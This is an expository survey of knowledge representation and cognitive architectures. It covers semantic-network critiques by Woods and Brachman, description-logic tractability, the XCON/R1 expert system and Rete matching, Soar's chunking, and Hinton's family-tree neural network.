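Anderson's group compared such models with the time people spent on each symbol of equations like *x* + 4 + 3 = 13. Each of the first three symbols took about 400 milliseconds. In the model, looking at and encoding the symbol takes 300 of these, and one production takes the other 100. The next plus sign took about 500 milliseconds, because it needed a second production. The 3 took about 550, because it also required retrieving 4 + 3 = 7. Anderson acknowledged that some choices about how to represent the equation were arbitrary.

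The most practical result was a series of computer tutors for geometry, algebra and programming. Each tutor contains productions that can solve the same problems as the student. It follows the student's work step by step, infers which productions the student is using, and chooses help and further problems accordingly. In *Problem Solving and Learning*, Anderson reports that students typically scored about one standard deviation higher than those in ordinary classes given the same amount of time, or reached the same level in a third to a half of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain moves an average student above about 84% of the comparison class. The reported figures come from the tutors' developers.

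The tutors also produced data on the theory. A one-semester course in the programming language Lisp required about 500 productions, and the tutor recorded students' errors on each. Errors fell sharply between the first and second use of a production and then declined slowly. This pattern appeared only when the researchers sorted the work by production, and progress looked disorderly when they sorted it by visible categories, such as writing variables. Students did not learn related productions at similar rates, which suggests that they learned each one separately.

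These learning curves are better evidence for productions than a program that reproduces one person's steps, because they come from many students and many problems. They support the claim that people learn a skill in small, separate parts, but they don't show that the brain stores those parts as symbolic rules. The teaching gains are even weaker evidence, because immediate feedback and extra practice on weak points could help students even if the theory of memory were wrong. Anderson attributed the gains to the tutors' accurate interpretation of students' work.

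## What a link means

The response-time experiments rested on the assumption that a labelled link has a definite meaning, which some AI researchers doubted. A person who knows English can understand an arrow marked "location" between "lawyer" and "park", but a program has only the rules its programmers wrote for following such arrows. Woods, who worked at Bolt Beranek and Newman, where Quillian and Collins had worked together, wrote in *What's in a Link* (1975) that there was "currently no 'theory' of semantic networks".

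Woods supported research on networks but wanted them to be logically adequate, meaning that they could represent exactly and unambiguously any interpretation a listener might give a sentence. A useful notation also needed procedures for translating sentences into it and drawing inferences from it.

### One picture, two programs

Woods's simplest example is a node, here called N, with two links:

- N —superclass→ telephone
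- N —modifier→ black

Woods called a link structural if it helps define what a node stands for, and assertional if it states a fact about something already identified. A node N with links to "telephone" and "black" could represent the concept of a black telephone, in which case both links are structural. It could also represent the claim that telephones are black, in which case the link to "black" is assertional.

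Suppose two programs store this network, and both know that there is a telephone in the hall but not what colour it is. Program A treats both links as a definition, and program B treats the link to "black" as a fact about all telephones:

| Question or new information | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the hall telephone black? | Unknown | Yes |
| The hall telephone turns out to be red | No conflict | Contradiction |
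| No black telephone exists anywhere | No conflict, since a concept can lack examples | Contradiction |

The stored data are identical, so nobody can predict the answers from the drawing alone.

The same confusion affects longer sentences. Many networks represented "the dog that bit the man had rabies" as two facts sharing a node for the dog, one about the bite and one about the disease. They stored exactly the same two facts for a sentence that picks out the dog by its rabies and reports the bite as news. This lost the difference between what identifies the dog and what is new information about it. Woods proposed an extra link from each node to a description of what the node was created to stand for.

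Suggestive names make such gaps easy to miss. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised these names as "wishful mnemonics". In a passage quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he objects to researchers who call a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". He suggests they call it "G0034" and see whether they can still convince anyone that it does part of the work of understanding. The same test works for links. If a programmer renames a "modifier" link to "G0035", readers have to examine the program to find out what the link does.

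### The several meanings of "is a"

The most common label in semantic networks was "is a", and it was also one of the least clear. In ordinary English it covers several relations:

- **Membership:** Tweety is a canary.
- **Inclusion:** A canary is a bird, so every canary belongs to the larger class.
- **Definition:** A bachelor is an unmarried man.
- **A statement about the class itself:** The canary is a species.

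A program that uses one link for all of these can draw false conclusions when it follows links up the hierarchy. It correctly infers that Tweety is a bird from "Tweety is a canary" and "a canary is a bird". But if it also stores "the canary is a species", it infers by the same steps that Tweety is a species.

In *What is-a is and isn't*, Brachman (1983) catalogued the common interpretations of "is a" links and pointed out differences between systems that looked very similar. He recommended splitting "is a" into its components and building new languages from them.

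In *Extending the Expressive Power of Semantic Networks*, Schubert (1976) also objected that many networks turned a property of one individual, such as Turing's being human, into a relation between two things so that it would fit on a link. Schubert accepted "Turing belongs to the class of human beings" as a paraphrase, but warned against treating a property as the same as a class. Even if humans are the only featherless bipeds, and the two classes are therefore the same, being human is a different property from being a featherless biped.

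### Sentences that do not fit on a link

A single link joins two nodes, but "John sold Mary a book" involves a seller, a buyer and an item. Woods favoured giving the sale its own node, with a link to each participant, much as Anderson gave each proposition a node. Each link is only part of the proposition, so none expresses a fact by itself. Programmers then had to avoid using the same label in two ways. An "agent" link from a particular act of loving identifies who loves, while one from the general concept "love" might restrict what kind of being can love.

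Even a person's height is hard to represent with links. For "John's height is 6 feet", a link can run from John to a value. For "John's height is greater than 6 feet", the link leads to a condition instead. To represent "John's height is greater than Sue's", the network needs a node for each height, even if the two turn out to be equal.

Other facts are less specific than the network's format allows. Robert Lindsay's family-tree program stored only parents and their children, and used these to work out who was an uncle. When told that Harry was John's uncle, it could not determine whether to make Harry the brother of John's mother or father. Woods concluded that a memory has to store some facts as vaguely as it receives them, even if it can infer similar facts from more basic ones.

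A network must also distinguish descriptions from the things they describe. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people discovered this only through astronomical observation. Woods therefore wanted a node for each description and a separate statement that they refer to the same object. Descriptions also need nodes when nothing fits them, since "I need a wrench" can be true even if there is no wrench.

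Maida and Shapiro (1982), in *Intensional Concepts in Propositional Semantic Networks*, went further and made every node stand for a concept. They discussed an example from John McCarthy in which Mike and Mary have the same telephone number. If Pat dialled Mike's number, Pat also dialled Mary's, but Pat can know Mike's number without knowing Mary's. Maida and Shapiro kept separate nodes for "Mike's number" and "Mary's number", so that the program could infer that Pat had dialled one from the fact that Pat had dialled the other, without making the same inference about knowing.

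On the view that nodes are concepts, a network models what someone believes, not the world itself. Schubert and two colleagues argued in 1979 that nodes already have both a meaning and a reference. In *Meinongian Semantics and Artificial Intelligence*, Rapaport (2013) later defended the view of nodes as concepts, drawing on the philosopher Alexius Meinong, who held that people can think about objects that don't exist.

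### Every and some

Words such as "every" and "some" caused the most serious difficulties. "Every integer is greater than some integer" has two interpretations:

- ∀*x* ∃*y* (*x* > *y*): for each integer there is a smaller one, which may be different each time. This is true.
- ∃*y* ∀*x* (*x* > *y*): a single integer is smaller than all of them. This is false.

Most networks attached "every" and "some" to nouns as if they were adjectives, which does not show whether the choice of *y* depends on *x*. Quillian's coders had similarly represented "six" as a tag, and numbers have the same problem. "Three lookouts saw two boats" can mean that three lookouts together saw the same two boats, that each lookout saw two boats, or that three lookouts saw each boat. If each lookout saw two, there could be from two to six boats.

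Woods described three adequate repairs. Stuart Shapiro had given "every" and "some" their own nodes, whose order shows which choice depends on which. Martin Kay had added links from *y* to whatever it depends on, in effect replacing *y* with a function *f*(*x*). Woods himself suggested treating "is greater than some integer" as a predicate that is true of every integer, an approach he believed nobody had tried in a network.

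Each repair had a drawback. Kay's method makes it hard to deny a statement, because adding "not" at the front gives the wrong result. Shapiro's method lengthens the paths between related concepts. A single "see" link might once have joined lookouts to boats, but the search now has to pass through nodes for "three" and "two". The longer paths matter because networks were supposed to both store facts and provide paths for associative search. Woods called the assumption that one structure could do both "merely an item of faith", and thought a separate index might be necessary.

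### From networks to logic

Schubert extended network notation with relations among any number of things, unrestricted use of "every" and "some", and operators for beliefs. Networks also needed better ways to combine facts, because most could deny only simple ones. A list of simple facts and denials cannot express that a lawyer is in the park or the bank without specifying which. Schubert showed how to translate his notation into logic, which already had a formal semantics, rather than giving the notation its own.

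Schubert still saw a practical advantage in networks, since gathering facts around one node helps programs find connections and compare descriptions. By 1983, when Israel published *Interpreting Network Formalisms*, other researchers were calling it a truism that networks are another way of writing logical formulas.

Israel and Brachman, in *Distinctions and Confusions*, identified the prototypes used in some networks as an exception. For example, in standard logic, "all birds fly" contradicts "ostriches are birds that do not fly". Collins and Quillian's network avoided this contradiction through the order of its search, but it gave no clear account of what "birds fly" means.

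Brachman's KL-ONE, first implemented in 1977, was an attempt to give networks clearer foundations. According to *Overview of KL-ONE*, its applications included understanding natural language, retrieving information and configuring computers. Weida (1991), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning with Definitional Taxonomies*, traces a family of languages, later known as description logics, back to KL-ONE.

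In such a language, people define concepts and the program works out the hierarchy. For example, it can place "person with at least three sons" below "person with at least two children" without anyone drawing a link between them. One description subsumes another if anything that fits the second must also fit the first because of how the two are built. *Living with CLASSIC* (Brachman, McGuinness and colleagues, 1991) describes subsumption as one of the key inferences in a later system of this kind.

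### The price of saying more

The program has to compute subsumption quickly, since other programs rely on the answers. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, studied how the time depends on the language. Their small language FL has four operators:

| Operator | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AND | (AND adult male person) | Everything that is an adult, male and a person |
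| ALL | (ALL child doctor) | Everything whose children are all doctors, including anything without children |
| SOME | (SOME child) | Everything with at least one child |
| RESTR | (RESTR child male) | The relation "son", a child who is male |

Without RESTR, a program can compare two descriptions in three steps:

1. Remove nested ANDs, so that each description becomes a plain list of parts.
2. Merge the restrictions on the same relation. "All children are doctors" and "all children are rich" become "all children are rich doctors".
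3. Check that every part of the more general description has a matching part in the more specific one. For an ALL, apply the same procedure to the descriptions inside it.

The time this takes grows at most with the square of the descriptions' length.

With RESTR, checking part by part no longer works. Suppose the specific description is of a man whose children are all rich and whose rich children are all surgeons. All his children must therefore be doctors, but the program has to combine both parts to infer this, and a longer description can require many such combinations. Brachman and Levesque showed how to translate any question about whether one statement in propositional logic implies another into a subsumption problem in FL. A fast method for subsumption would therefore also answer those logic questions quickly, which computer scientists strongly believe is impossible in general. Trying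 every combination of truth values for 30 statements means checking about a billion cases.

Brachman and Levesque called this sudden change a "computational cliff". Its location is hard to predict. Subsumption remained tractable when they added minimum numbers and chains of relations to the language without RESTR, which was enough to define "person with at least two grandchildren". *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Levesque and Brachman, 1985) argues that the same trade-off between expressive power and speed underlies the differences among many existing representations.

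Nebel (1988) proved that complete reasoning was intractable for two more KL-ONE descendants, BACK and KANDOR, although researchers had thought KANDOR was fast. Nebel concluded that the same holds for any non-trivial description language, but that depends on what counts as trivial. A later language, EL, allows descriptions such as "has a child who is a doctor" but not "all of whose children are doctors". Subsumption in EL is tractable, and builders of large medical vocabularies have found the language expressive enough. The intractability results also concern the worst case, and programs for more expressive languages often work well on the descriptions people actually write.

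### Words connected only with words

Logic makes a network's inferences precise, but it does not connect the network's symbols to the world. The psychologists Philip Johnson-Laird, Douglas Herrmann and Roger Chaffin argued in *Only Connections* (1984) that network theories connect words with other words but do not explain how words refer to things. The philosopher David Lewis had made a similar objection to linguists in 1972, arguing that translating English into other symbols explains its meaning only to someone who already understands those symbols.

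Johnson-Laird used seating arrangements to show that the situation a statement refers to can affect what can be inferred from it. If Ann, Bob and Carol sit along one side of a table, with Ann on Bob's right and Bob on Carol's right, then Ann is on Carol's right. Around a small circular table, she may be on Carol's left. A link labelled "on the right of" therefore cannot have one fixed rule for every situation. Johnson-Laird thought people solve such problems by building a mental model of the arrangement.

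Brachman and Levesque's semantics does not answer this criticism. They count one description as subsuming another only if the relation holds whatever the basic words refer to. The program can therefore infer that every adult male person is a person without being able to recognise one. By contrast, Woods had proposed that knowing what "snow is white" means requires a procedure for deciding whether it is true, and he built question-answering systems on that principle.

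The criticism is serious for networks as theories of meaning, but it matters less for Anderson's theory of retrieval, whose predictions do not depend on what "lawyer" refers to.

### Explicit relations in databases

A database can be useful without a theory of how words refer to things, because its users already know what the words refer to. A pharmacist can use a record that one drug interacts with another even if nothing in the computer links the names to the actual drugs. This helps explain why explicit relations remained useful in databases after they became less popular as models of the mind.

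In 2004 the World Wide Web Consortium adopted the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which people use to define the classes and relations in data on the Semantic Web. Sowa describes the resulting graph as a large semantic network. OWL's main version for automated reasoning is based on description logic. The 2009 revision, OWL 2, has several restricted versions that are less expressive but allow faster reasoning, including one based on EL.

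Companies and public projects maintain knowledge graphs, large collections of facts stored as labelled relations. Google popularised the name in 2012 with the graph behind its search results. Wikidata, a public graph that volunteers edit, has more than 100 million entries and is still in use in 2026. Some developers connect such graphs to language models as external memory.

Wikidata's design deals with several of the problems that Woods and Brachman described. It has separate relations for "instance of" and "subclass of", so an editor would use the first to record that Tweety is a canary and the second to record that canaries are birds. Editors can also attach details to a statement that a simple triple can't hold, such as the dates when someone held an office.

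People still have to choose the links. Soldatova (2010) warned those who build ontologies (formal vocabularies, such as those written in OWL) against overusing "is a" just because it is easy, and noted that a wider range of relations lets users ask more types of question. Other formats have this problem too. Woods (2007), in *Meaning and Links*, applied the same ideas to database tables, records and the classes of object-oriented programs. A "height" column in a table needs a rule for whether an entry is an exact value, a minimum or an estimate.

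## Production systems at work

Production systems found practical use in expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human experts to a specialised task. XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure its computers, was one of the first that a company used every day. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon University called it R1. They kept the production cycle from Newell and Simon's models of thought but dropped the limit of about seven elements in working memory, because they wanted correct configurations rather than a model of human short-term memory.

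### Configuring a computer

DEC let customers choose the parts of a computer individually, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Some orders lacked necessary parts or combined incompatible ones. Employees known as technical editors worked out each configuration and gave diagrams to the technicians who assembled the machine. John McDermott, who led the development of R1, recalls in *The Formative Years* that DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this work with conventional programs. He is not the same person as Drew McDermott, the critic of suggestive names.

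R1 began with a single model, the VAX-11/780. In *R1*, McDermott (1980) counted about 420 components for it, each with about eight relevant properties, or more than 3,300 facts. R1 kept these in a database and copied them into working memory as needed. The rules for combining components were harder to collect because many were unwritten. McDermott drew 480 rules from experts and added 292 for general tasks such as counting and printing the results.

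R1 divided the task into subtasks, such as filling a cabinet or choosing cables, and nearly all its rules applied only within one of them. Three of the rules for power supplies, slightly shortened, show how they worked together:

- **General rule.** If a module in a cabinet needs a power supply, and a supply and a space for it are available, put the supply in that space.
- **Special rule.** If the module is a unibus adaptor, and a regulator of type H7101 is also available, put in both the supply and the regulator.
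- **Missing part.** If the module is a unibus adaptor and no such regulator is available, add one to the order.

When a general rule and a more specific rule both matched, R1 used the more specific one. A developer could therefore handle an exception by adding a rule, without changing the general one.

A typical order took R1 about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible ways to continue at each. R1 still needed little search, because its rules ordered the decisions so that it rarely had to go back. This worked only if the information available at each step was enough to choose an acceptable action, and if that action affected only later decisions. R1 did need to search when fitting circuit boards into boxes, where it sometimes had to try several arrangements. Human configurers, especially novices, backtracked more often. R1 performed the task well partly because it worked differently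 from people, so its success is not evidence that people think with production systems.

### Objects with attributes in OPS5

McDermott wrote R1 in OPS4, a production-system language, and his group rewrote it in 1980 in the next version, OPS5. Charles Forgy was the main designer of both. A condition in OPS4 was a list of symbols, so its meaning depended on their order. OPS5 also allowed objects with named attributes. For example, working memory might contain these two elements:

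- **component** — name: drive-1; type: disk drive; ports: 1; voltage: 120
- **connection** — from: drive-1; to: bus-2

A condition needs to include only the attributes that matter. "A component whose type is disk drive and whose name is *d*" matches the first element regardless of its voltage. A second condition, "a connection from *d* to *b*", then matches only a connection from the same drive and binds *b* to bus-2. The connection is an explicit relation, so rules can read or change it without changing the description of the drive.

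Matching part of a description also simplified the program. R1 could now fetch everything relevant about a component at once and store it as a single element, so McDermott's group removed about 50 rules that had retrieved further details from the database.

### How Rete avoids repeated work

An interpreter that compares every condition with every element on every cycle repeats nearly all its work, because each rule changes only a few elements. Forgy's Rete algorithm avoids this by turning the rules into a network of tests that remembers earlier results:

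1. When an element enters working memory, the interpreter runs it through tests that concern a single element, such as whether its type is "disk drive". Rules with the same test share one node in the network.
2. The network stores each element that passes with the conditions it satisfies.
3. Further nodes combine elements that satisfy different conditions of a rule, checking that shared variables have the same value. They store these partial matches too.
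4. A combination that satisfies all of a rule's conditions goes on the list of rules that can apply. When an element leaves working memory, the interpreter removes the matches that depended on it.

McDermott's figures for R1 give an idea of the saving. Its 772 rules had an average of 6.27 conditions, or about 4,840 altogether. Suppose working memory holds 200 elements and a rule changes three of them:

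| Method | Comparisons per cycle |
|---|---:|
| Compare every condition with every element | 4,840 × 200 = 968,000 |
| Compare every condition with the changed elements only | 4,840 × 3 = 14,520 |
| Also share the tests for the current subtask | 3,496 × 3 = 10,488 |

The last row is based on the two conditions each rule had about the current subtask, 1,544 in all. Because R1 had only 100 subtasks, 200 shared tests can replace those conditions. The table leaves out the work of combining elements in step 3, which can be much larger, and Rete needs extra computer memory to store its matches.

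R1's cycles took about 150 milliseconds on average, almost regardless of how many rules and elements it had. At 1,000 cycles per order, an order took two and a half minutes, the processing time McDermott reports for late 1979. Orders then became more complex, and DEC moved R1 to a slower computer, so by August 1980 the average was about 15 minutes.

### Growth and accuracy

The first version took McDermott about three months. He then showed experts its output for more orders and asked them to find mistakes. Each discussion typically produced one rule to correct the mistake and several more for related situations the expert now remembered. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit) describes the program's later growth from inside DEC, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives its size after seven years.

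| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---:|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special cases added |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten in OPS5 |
| December 1980 | 850 | New functions and corrections |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 models made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | After seven years of growth |

In late 1979, six experts checked R1's configurations of 50 recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order and about an hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that human configurers did not normally work out. DEC began using the program in January 1980, and many people there expected that it would soon get at least 90% of orders right.

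From May to December 1980, however, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports divided fairly evenly among five causes: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order as entered, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. Only the first three were faults in R1. If each report concerned one problem, R1 made mistakes on roughly 24% of orders. That is close to the rate in the test, where 12 mistakes could affect at most 24% of the orders, so the test had given little reason to expect 90% so soon.

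Accuracy later improved. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a page for students, reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95–98% accuracy. It also repeats an estimate that XCON saved DEC $25 million a year, but doesn't explain the calculation. The saving is harder to establish than the number of orders because it depends on what DEC would otherwise have spent on technical editors and on correcting faulty orders.

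### Why the rules became hard to maintain

About half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, according to Soloway and colleagues. That is about 12 rules every working day. DEC kept introducing new components, and people kept finding new uses for the program. Of the 350 or so rules that McDermott's group and DEC added in the second half of 1980, only about 100 filled gaps that problem reports had revealed. The others provided new functions, such as planning where the cabinets would stand in a customer's room.

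Some of these needs surprised the developers. R1 added any parts that an order lacked, which was one of the main reasons for building it. But when a factory received an incomplete order, it assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest. The factory couldn't use R1's diagrams of the completed order for this, so the developers made R1 configure incomplete orders a second time without the additions. The change took about 50 rules and hardly affected the existing ones. This supports the claim that rules make a program easy to extend, at least while it is small.

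The same independence makes a large rule set hard to understand. The three power-supply rules don't refer to one another, but the missing-part rule puts a regulator into working memory, which allows the special rule to match. If a developer changes the missing-part rule so that it records the regulator under a different name, the special rule no longer matches, and the general rule may install a power supply without the regulator. The program reports no error, and the text of the special rule is unchanged. To predict the effect of an edit, a developer has to find every rule that might read or change the same elements.

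Gaps in the rules can be equally hard to notice. R1 left a subtask when no more of its rules matched. McDermott's group had removed about 100 rules that tested whether a subtask had achieved its goal, because the other rules were supposed to cover everything necessary. This was efficient when the rules were complete, but if one was missing, R1 left the subtask as if it had finished. R1 represented its subtasks only as names, with no description of their purpose, so it could not reason from purpose as a person can when they meet an unfamiliar component.

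Experts could easily describe the broad structure of the task, but they remembered many of the details only when they saw a mistake. They assured McDermott that they had told him everything about two subtasks, so he wrote those as ordinary Lisp routines. They had left things out, and his group later rewrote the routines as rules. R1 needed about twice as many rules for special situations as for the basic task.

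Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's staff needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could take over XCON. The company later set up a training programme with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Rewriting could make the rules easier to follow. In 1980, for example, McDermott's group eliminated about 150 rules by removing redundancy and finding simpler methods. By 1987, XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, and DEC was writing its successor in RIME, a new rule language meant to make maintenance easier. The market for expert systems collapsed at the end of the 1980s.

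### Soar

XCON depended on people to find its mistakes and write new rules. Newell wanted a program that could do many different tasks and learn from its own problem solving, as he had argued in 1972. Soar, which he developed with Laird and Rosenbloom, began in 1982 (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992, *In Pursuit of Mind*). It is a cognitive architecture, which *Symbolic architectures for cognition* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1989) defines as the fixed system of mechanisms that underlies and produces cognitive behaviour. The paper compares an architecture to a computer's hardware, which stays the same while its programs change.

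Soar's working memory is a graph of triples, each with an identifier, an attribute and a value. The fact about the lawyer would need four:

- (state-1, fact, fact-1)
- (fact-1, subject, lawyer)
- (fact-1, relation, in)
- (fact-1, location, park)

The last three triples form the graph that Anderson used for long-term memory. In Soar, this graph holds what the program is currently working on, and the first triple connects it to the current state of the problem. Soar's long-term memory originally consisted only of productions. Soar's developers later added separate long-term stores for facts and past events, so current versions can also keep triples permanently.

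Soar lets all matching productions apply rather than using a fixed rule to choose between them. Some propose operators, or possible next actions, while others express preferences between operators. If the preferences identify one operator, Soar selects it. Otherwise, Soar reaches an impasse and automatically creates a subgoal to resolve it. An impasse also arises if no production proposes an operator or if none can carry out the selected one.

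Suppose a Soar program is filling a backplane, a board with slots for circuit modules:

1. The backplane has four free slots. Rules propose inserting module A, which needs four slots, or module B, which needs two. No rule prefers either, so Soar reaches an impasse.
2. Soar creates a substate, a temporary part of working memory for working on the choice.
3. In the substate, other rules try out each insertion without committing to it. Module A fills the backplane, while module B leaves two slots empty.
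4. A rule passes a preference for module A back to the original state. This resolves the impasse, and Soar discards the substate.

Soar then learns from the result by chunking. It traces the preference back to the elements of the original state it depended on, and makes them the conditions of a new production. If a backplane has four free slots, and one proposed module needs four while another needs two, the new production creates a preference for the first. Soar replaces the modules' names with variables, so the rule applies to any modules of these sizes. The rule leaves out details that didn't affect the preference, such as the customer's name. Next time, the rule creates the preference at once, so no impasse arises.

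Chunking resembles knowledge compilation in Anderson's ACT, since both replace several steps of reasoning with one production. In 1985, Rosenbloom, Laird, McDermott and their colleagues used Soar to rebuild part of R1. When their version lacked a rule for a choice, it could search and then learn a rule from the search, which addresses R1's weakness on unfamiliar cases. But a chunk can carry over errors from the reasoning that produced it. If the rules in the substate ignored the limit on electrical power, the new rule would ignore it too, and Soar would apply it without trying the alternatives.

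### Rules that cost more than they save

A learned rule also has a cost, because the interpreter has to match it even on cycles when it does not apply. Steven Minton, who studied this problem in another learning program, PRODIGY, estimated the value of a rule as

utility = average saving × frequency of use − average matching cost.

A learned rule that saves 500 milliseconds when it applies, but applies only once in 1,000 cycles, saves an average of 0.5 milliseconds per cycle. If matching it takes 1 millisecond per cycle, learning the rule slows the program down. PRODIGY measured how much time its learned rules took to match and how much they saved, and discarded those that took more time than they saved.

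In Soar, some individual chunks took an extremely large amount of computation to match. Suppose a chunk has ten conditions that follow a chain of links, such as from a cabinet to a box and from the box to a module, and each link leads to three possible values. Rete stores partial matches but does not limit their number, so it may have to store as many as 88,572 for this one rule. That figure comes from the same sum as Quillian's estimate of the paths from a single word.

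Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom proposed allowing each attribute of an object only one value, which limits the chain to ten partial matches. However, a program can then no longer represent the modules in a box as several values of the box's "contains" attribute. It needs another structure, such as a list, and the rules it learns may be less general. Brachman and Levesque had found a similar trade-off in description languages.

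A large number of rules can slow a program down, even if each rule takes little computation. Doorenbos (1993), in *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules*, found that Rete and a rival algorithm, Treat, did not scale well in several learning systems. One reason was that a change to working memory affected more rules as the total grew. In R1, by contrast, the number of rules had almost no effect on the time per cycle.

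Many of the affected rules could not apply anyway, because nothing satisfied their earlier conditions. Ordinary Rete still visits the nodes that would combine a new element with these missing matches. Doorenbos changed the algorithm to disconnect such nodes until there was something to combine, and two of the systems then learned more than 100,000 rules, about 16 times as many as XCON had in 1987, without slowing down significantly. Fast matching would not have solved XCON's maintenance problem, though, because DEC's staff had to understand the rules they changed. A program that learns its own rules avoids some of that work, but people may still need to find out which rules caused a mistake.

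### Soar today

Soar has also had large applications. In 1997, Soar programs with more than 5,000 rules flew simulated aircraft in a US military exercise. Soar is now free and open source. Laird and his colleagues have connected it to language models as a new source of knowledge.

In 2024, James Kirk, Robert Wray, Peter Lindes and Laird published experiments with a simulated robot that learned household and office tasks, such as tidying a kitchen. The robot's Soar program prompted a language model for several suggestions about where objects should go. It checked whether it could interpret and act on each one, prompted the model to repair unsuitable ones, and selected among the rest. The robot completed 77–94% of its tasks without human oversight and 100% when a person could approve or reject the proposed goals. The language model supplied the kind of knowledge that XCON's developers had to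 get from interviews, and Soar's explicit symbols allowed the program to check that knowledge against the objects in front of the robot. Many of the goals depended on preferences, such as where a particular user keeps the mugs, which neither Soar nor the language model could determine without asking the user. In 2025, Wray, Kirk and Laird compared language-model agents with Soar and other architectures to identify which designs recur in the agents and which abilities the agents still lack.

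## Networks that learned relations

Quillian's coders drew every link by hand, and XCON's developers collected hundreds of rules from experts. Geoffrey Hinton wanted a neural network to store the same kind of fact and, eventually, to learn its own way to represent it. The resulting networks are models of long-term memory. *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989) locates such a network's long-term knowledge in the weights, or strengths, of the connections between units, and most of its short-term knowledge in the units' current activity.

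### Triples as patterns of activity

In 1981, Hinton proposed storing a triple such as (Clyde, colour, grey), where Clyde is an elephant, as a pattern across three groups of units, much like the twelve-unit pattern for the lawyer in the park. Each group has two-way connections to a fourth group, whose units respond to combinations of features across the triple.

Hinton stored a fact by adjusting the weights so that the whole pattern was stable, meaning the units kept one another unchanged. To retrieve Clyde's colour, the network starts with only the patterns for "Clyde" and "colour". The units then update one another until they stop changing, and the third group shows the pattern for grey.

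Similar concepts share active units, so they inherit facts without the upward search used in Collins and Quillian's model. Given "Elmer" (another elephant) and "colour", the network settles on grey even if it has no stored fact about Elmer's colour. The network can also handle exceptions, because the units that distinguish a white elephant from the others can outweigh the shared ones.

Separate groups for each role give the same person different patterns in different roles. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) considers the objections that this seems wasteful and that it leaves unclear how the John in "John hit Mary" relates to the John in "Mary divorced John". On waste, he replies that a network retrieving facts with John as the agent needs a cue for that combination, since separate cues for "John" and "agent" would also match facts in which John plays another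 role. To connect the two Johns, the 1981 proposal included a single standard pattern for each concept and a mechanism for translating it into the patterns for particular roles.

A more practical limitation of the 1981 network was that Hinton had to choose the patterns. Many researchers picked them at random, but random patterns for two elephants are no more alike than those for an elephant and a teapot, so what a network learns about one elephant does not carry over to the other.

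### The family-tree experiment

In 1986, Hinton trained a network to find useful patterns on its own. The training facts came from two family trees with the same structure, one of twelve English people and one of twelve Italians. Colin in the English tree has the same position as Alfonso in the Italian one. The relations were father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece.

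The network received a person and a relation, such as Colin and "aunt", and had to switch on the unit for each person who was a correct answer. Hinton counted 104 such pairs with an answer. Eight of them have two answers, because Colin, his sister Charlotte and their Italian counterparts each have two aunts and two uncles, so the trees contain 112 separate triples of person, relation and answer.

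| Layer | Units |
|---|---|
| Input | 24 for the first person, 12 for the relation |
| Second | 6 for the first person, 6 for the relation |
| Third | 12 that combine the person with the relation |
| Fourth | 6 for the second person |
| Output | 24, one for each possible answer |

Each person had one input unit, so the input gave no clue about who resembled whom. But the second layer had only six units for 24 people, which forced the network to represent them with overlapping patterns. It learned these by back-propagation:

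1. **Forward pass.** Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights of their connections and adds them up. It converts the total *x* into an activity *y* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), which is always between 0 and 1.
2. **Error.** The procedure compares each output with the desired value *d* and computes *E* = ½ Σ (*y* − *d*)².
3. **Backward pass.** It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. For a connection from unit *i* to output unit *j*, the answer is (*y*ⱼ − *d*ⱼ) × *y*ⱼ(1 − *y*ⱼ) × *y*ᵢ. For lower layers, it passes the errors back through the connections.
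4. **Adjustment.** It changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose an output unit has an activity of 0.6 when it should have 0.8, and the unit below it has an activity of 0.5. The formula gives −0.2 × 0.24 × 0.5 = −0.024. At the learning rate of 0.01 that Hinton used for most of the training, this example adds only 0.00024 to the weight. Hinton also added momentum, which can make steady changes up to ten times as large. Training still took 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 cases. By then the network answered all 100 correctly, with activities above 0.8 for the right units and below 0.2 for the others.

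Hinton then examined what the six units for the first person had come to represent:

- **Nationality.** One unit mainly distinguished English people from Italians. Most of the others ignored the difference, so Colin and Alfonso had similar patterns, and learning about one family helped with the other.
- **Generation.** Another unit was most active for one end of the family tree and least active for the other, with an intermediate level for the middle generation.
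- **Branch.** A third unit showed which side of the family a person belonged to.

None of these features appeared in the training data. The network also did not encode the first person's sex, which a human designer would probably have included. Each of the twelve relations determines the sex of the answer, so the first person's sex adds no information. One of the six relation units served only to predict the sex of the answer.

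With such features, the network can store many facts as a few regularities, which Hinton called micro-inferences. For example, an aunt has the same nationality as her nephew, is one generation older and is female. Margaret, Victoria and Jennifer all fit this description for Colin. The network needs further features to exclude Victoria, who is Colin's mother.

Hinton tested whether the network could go beyond its training data by giving it the four remaining cases. He trained it twice from different random weights, and it got all four right in one run and three in the other. An answer counted as right only if the correct unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below. A method that relied on direct correlations between people and answers would have done badly, because the training data paired these people only with other answers. The result shows that the network had found some of the structure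 of the family trees, but four cases are very few.

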